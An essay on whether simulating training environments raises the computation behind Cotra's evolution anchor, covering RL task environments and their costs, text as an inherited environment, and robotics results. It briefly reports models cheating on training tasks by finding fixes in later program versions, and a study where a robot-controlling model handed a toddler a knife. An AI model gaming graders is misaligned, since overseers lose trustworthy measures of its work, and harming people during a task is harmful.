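The formula leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. If that takes E FLOP per second of experience, F becomes F + E, and the total grows by a factor of 1 + E/F. An environment that takes a hundredth as much computation as the model adds 1% to the total, and one that takes as much as the model doubles it.

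Cotra expected E to be small for several reasons. Text, images and recordings take almost no computation to serve. Some abstract mathematical worlds also take very little computation to run, and she thought they would probably be rich enough for extremely intelligent agents, though she wasn't confident. Video games take more, but in 2020 the game engine and the agent playing it used roughly similar amounts, and agents could still improve at the same games by getting larger. If a world needs several intelligent agents, they can all be copies of the model in training.

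OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra counts as about 100 human lifetimes of reading. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that training took about 10^23 FLOP, or 3 × 10^11 per token. Even if fetching each token from storage took 1,000 operations, supplying this text environment would add about three parts in a billion to the training compute.

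A recording is a limited environment, though, because it can't respond when an agent tries something new. AlphaGo began by imitating expert players but improved by playing against itself, and its successor learned without any expert games. If general AI had needed that kind of practice in a detailed physical world, Cotra's assumption could have been wrong.

### Text first, then tasks with a grader

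Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, as Barber and Denain describe it in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful strategies more likely. They interviewed 18 people at AI labs and start-ups. OpenAI started the trend towards this kind of training with its o1 model, which it trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs have since added office tasks such as filing expenses and updating customer records.

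In a typical software task, the environment is a copy of a program with a bug in it. The model can read files and run code, and the grader checks whether the repaired program passes its tests. Other environments are imitation websites, such as a copy of Airbnb where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Most mathematics problems need no environment, because the model only has to work out an answer.

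These small worlds share some problems with simulated evolution. A model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, so labs look for tasks it solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. DeepMind filtered tasks in XLand in a similar way. Models also cheat, for example by finding the fix in a later version of the same program. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important quality of an environment.

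The method has worked very well. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, attribute major gains in capability to the growing amount of computation that labs use for reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, cite AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It was the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

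AlphaProof's results support Cotra's view that a mathematical world can be deep and still take little compute to simulate. Its environment was little more than statements to prove and a program to check the proofs, yet practice there took it well beyond the proofs that people had written. Cotra also considered the bolder possibility that such an environment might be enough to train a transformative model. Nobody has shown that yet. AlphaProof started from human proofs, and language models start from human writing.

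### What the environments cost

The best public figures are in dollars. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what a lab would soon spend on computation for each training task. They assumed that the model attempts a task 64 times and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, and that a million tokens are worth $15, the price of output from xAI's Grok 4:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

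If the lab uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. This is probably an overestimate, because the price to customers normally includes a profit. The three also work for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, and they conclude that labs should pay more for them. If each attempt takes about 100,000 tokens, the length they reported for 2025, the five runs cost $480.

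Building a task costs a similar amount. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and up to $20,000 for a few complex software tasks. An imitation website costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a product like the messaging service Slack costs about $300,000. One replica can support hundreds of tasks. If the Slack replica is used for 300, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

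Across a whole company, environments seem to cost less than computation. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI is projected to spend around $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026. The first figure is about 5% of the second, though the companies differ in size.

Most of this money pays people to invent tasks, build them and make sure that models can't cheat. This gives some support to the objection to the evolution anchor, since labs do have to keep paying programmers to extend their hand-written worlds. Automation may reduce the cost. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a system called AutoEnv, in which language models write environments for about $4 each. But quality is a problem. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that there were many useless environments because people let AI write buggy copies of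 websites.

The computation for running the software is harder to estimate. In *RL Environments at Scale*, Brown (2025) mentions running thousands of attempts and sandboxes on hundreds of GPUs, where a sandbox is a sealed-off computer in which a model can safely run programs. That suggests about ten sandboxes per GPU. If each keeps one processor core busy at 10^11 FLOP/s, the ten together use about a thousandth of the computation a data-centre GPU can do. The difference in money is much smaller. If a core rents for 5 cents an hour and a GPU for $2, the sandboxes add 25% to the bill. These figures are rough guesses, and they leave out the time GPUs spend waiting for slow software. Even so, they would have to be very wrong for the environment to cost several times as much as the model.

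Cotra's assumption has therefore held up for the approach that developers took. Her argument about game engines has been tested less, because most developers stopped using them. According to Silver and Sutton, agents trained in simulators were too narrow, and researchers largely dropped the method in favour of language models.

### Unnecessary, or already paid for?

The simplest interpretation is that today's AI did not need a rich simulated world. Current models can write software and prove theorems, even though nobody simulated a natural environment such as a savanna to train them.

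Text is itself a complex environment, however. A model has to continue a chemistry paper, a love letter and a tax form in different ways. Like chess, text takes little computation to run but requires a great deal of knowledge. This fits the claim that general intelligence needs a complex environment, and counts against the claim that such environments take a lot of computation. There is less support for the claim that intelligence needs a wide range of action, because a model acquires much of its ability by learning to predict text, and its guesses during that training don't affect what comes next.

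On another interpretation, the rich world was necessary, but nature had already provided it. People wrote the text that models learn from, using brains that evolved among predators, fruit trees and rivals. A model can learn from this text that glass breaks or that friends resent being lied to, without having to live through the events. It also doesn't have to evolve a language from nothing.

We can roughly estimate how much thought went into GPT-3's training text from the time needed to type it. Typing its 300 billion tokens at one per second would take about 10,000 years. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, the typists' brains would perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, about 3,000 times as much as GPT-3's training. This leaves out the decades each writer spent growing up, and all of evolution. But much of the writing is repetitive, so getting the same benefit wouldn't require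 redoing all this thinking.

Silver and Sutton make the same point with a thought experiment. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits living in objects, while one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from the first explanation to the second by testing their ideas against the world. Text from the 2020s contains the results of those tests, which a model could not have worked out from older text by reasoning alone.

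Human writing can't explain everything today's AI can do, because AlphaProof solved new problems whose answers weren't among the proofs it started from. Practice with graders that take little compute to run seems to have provided much of the ability to go beyond what people had written. But general ability does seem to start with human writing, since the AI systems that can do a bit of everything all began with it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned without human games and found strategies for chess and Go that no person had thought of, but it could only play board games. DeepMind's AdA handled new tasks only within its own simulated space.

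Both interpretations can be right, because they answer the two questions that Ahuja and Schmidt separated. The first is whether engineers need a simulated world to build AI, and so far they haven't. The second is how intelligence arises where none exists, and language models provide little evidence about that, since none of them started from nothing. The first question is the one that matters for a forecast, because developers don't have to repeat what nature has already done unless they exhaust what they inherited from it.

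### The case for returning to interaction

Silver and Sutton think labs have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. They also argue that imitating people can make an AI competent at a wide range of tasks but probably can't make it superhuman at many important ones. They expect the next generation of agents to learn mainly from their own experience, over years instead of short conversations. These agents would use computers and laboratory instruments directly, and their rewards would come from measurable results. For example, a health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results.

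Silver and Sutton also cite the hypothesis that a single reward, pursued effectively enough, could produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal in a complex environment may require many skills. This is close to the objection's claim about natural selection. But they mostly want agents to learn in the real world, because agents trained in simulators never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones.

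Training an agent in the real world avoids the computation needed to simulate an environment, but the real world can't be sped up. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar trained on 10,000 human lifetimes of StarCraft, or about 320,000 years. A million copies of an agent could collect that much real experience in four months if they could pool what they learned. But adding copies wouldn't shorten a lesson that takes ten years to unfold.

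Both men have since founded companies. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Huang and Lin explain in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* why the venture firm Sequoia invested in it. The company plans to build an agent that learns everything from the consequences of its own actions in "a world built to teach it", with no imitation and no pre-training on human data. The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) fund has also invested, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company has a partnership with Google Cloud for computing power.

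Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In the Sequoia podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake". They believe the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, which seems to put them at odds with anyone who hopes to build a good enough world in software.

Ineffable's plan is the closest thing to a modern version of the rerun that the evolution anchor describes, with reinforcement learning in place of natural selection. It is still only a plan, and investors' descriptions of it are sales material. If the plan produced a generally capable agent, the computation spent on that agent's world would be the first real measurement of what it takes to simulate such an environment, but a failure would be much harder to interpret.

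### Robots

Robotics is the hardest test of what AI can learn from text. If language models got their abilities from writing, they should be good at the parts of physical tasks that people describe and bad at the parts that nobody puts into words, such as how firmly to hold an egg.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into a ranking. In November 2026, language models took the first two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system could do 43% of the tasks reliably that month, meaning in at least four attempts out of five. The figure was 25% in August 2026 and 17% in August 2025. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

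In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Fifty practice attempts are very few compared with AlphaStar's 10,000 lifetimes, so any success in the new scenes must come mostly from the model's earlier training.

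Google DeepMind combines the two approaches. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a model that turns images and instructions directly into movements. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. A separate model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time. Google did not disclose the number of attempts, so that rate could come from 25 attempts or 1,000.

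The failures show more about what text leaves out. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, another Chinese report, covers a simulated contest in which four leading models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to it at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands, so it could follow the instruction but had not come up with it itself.

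In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) directly compared how Claude models handled the same six everyday situations in writing and as controllers of a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The gap is still good evidence that knowing something in words is different from being able to act on it in a physical setting, but it doesn't show that training in a richer world would close the gap. Poor visual perception may explain part of it, since noisy images lowered every model's score in the RoboColiseum contest.

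If robots do need a lot of simulated practice, the computation looks feasible. One consumer graphics card can generate over 100,000 seconds of robot-arm experience per second, so a thousand cards could produce AlphaStar's 10,000 lifetimes in little more than a day. Scenes full of colliding objects might take 500 times as long, or about a year and a half.

### What this does to the evolution anchor

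According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computation available for training has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Six years of that growth would take GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to about 2 × 10^26. By Cotra's estimate, the world's animals performed that much computation in 20 seconds of evolution. In 2020 she made a similar comparison, arguing that if engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. The case that engineers are more efficient is far stronger now that models trained with seconds' worth of evolution's computation can write software and outrank specialised systems at controlling robots.

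For predicting dates, then, it hardly matters whether simulating the environment would push the anchor above 10^41 FLOP, because that is already about 500 trillion times what such a training run uses. Forecasters now use other evidence. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, notes that the AI Futures Project now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better AI, to begin in 2027. The project bases this forecast on recent progress in automating AI research.

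If current methods stall, how much the evolutionary anchor understates the computation needed depends on why they stall. If the learning algorithms are missing something, researchers could look for better ones in the same environments, which take little computation to run, and Cotra's assumption would still hold. If models have learned all they can from human writing, their replacements would need another source of experience, and the small amount of computation needed to supply text is no guide to how much that source would require. The objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* is strongest in this second case. Someone who gives the anchor a 10% weight, as Cotra did, and assigns half of that weight to futures where models exhaust what text can teach, should worry about the computation needed for environments in about 5% of possible futures.
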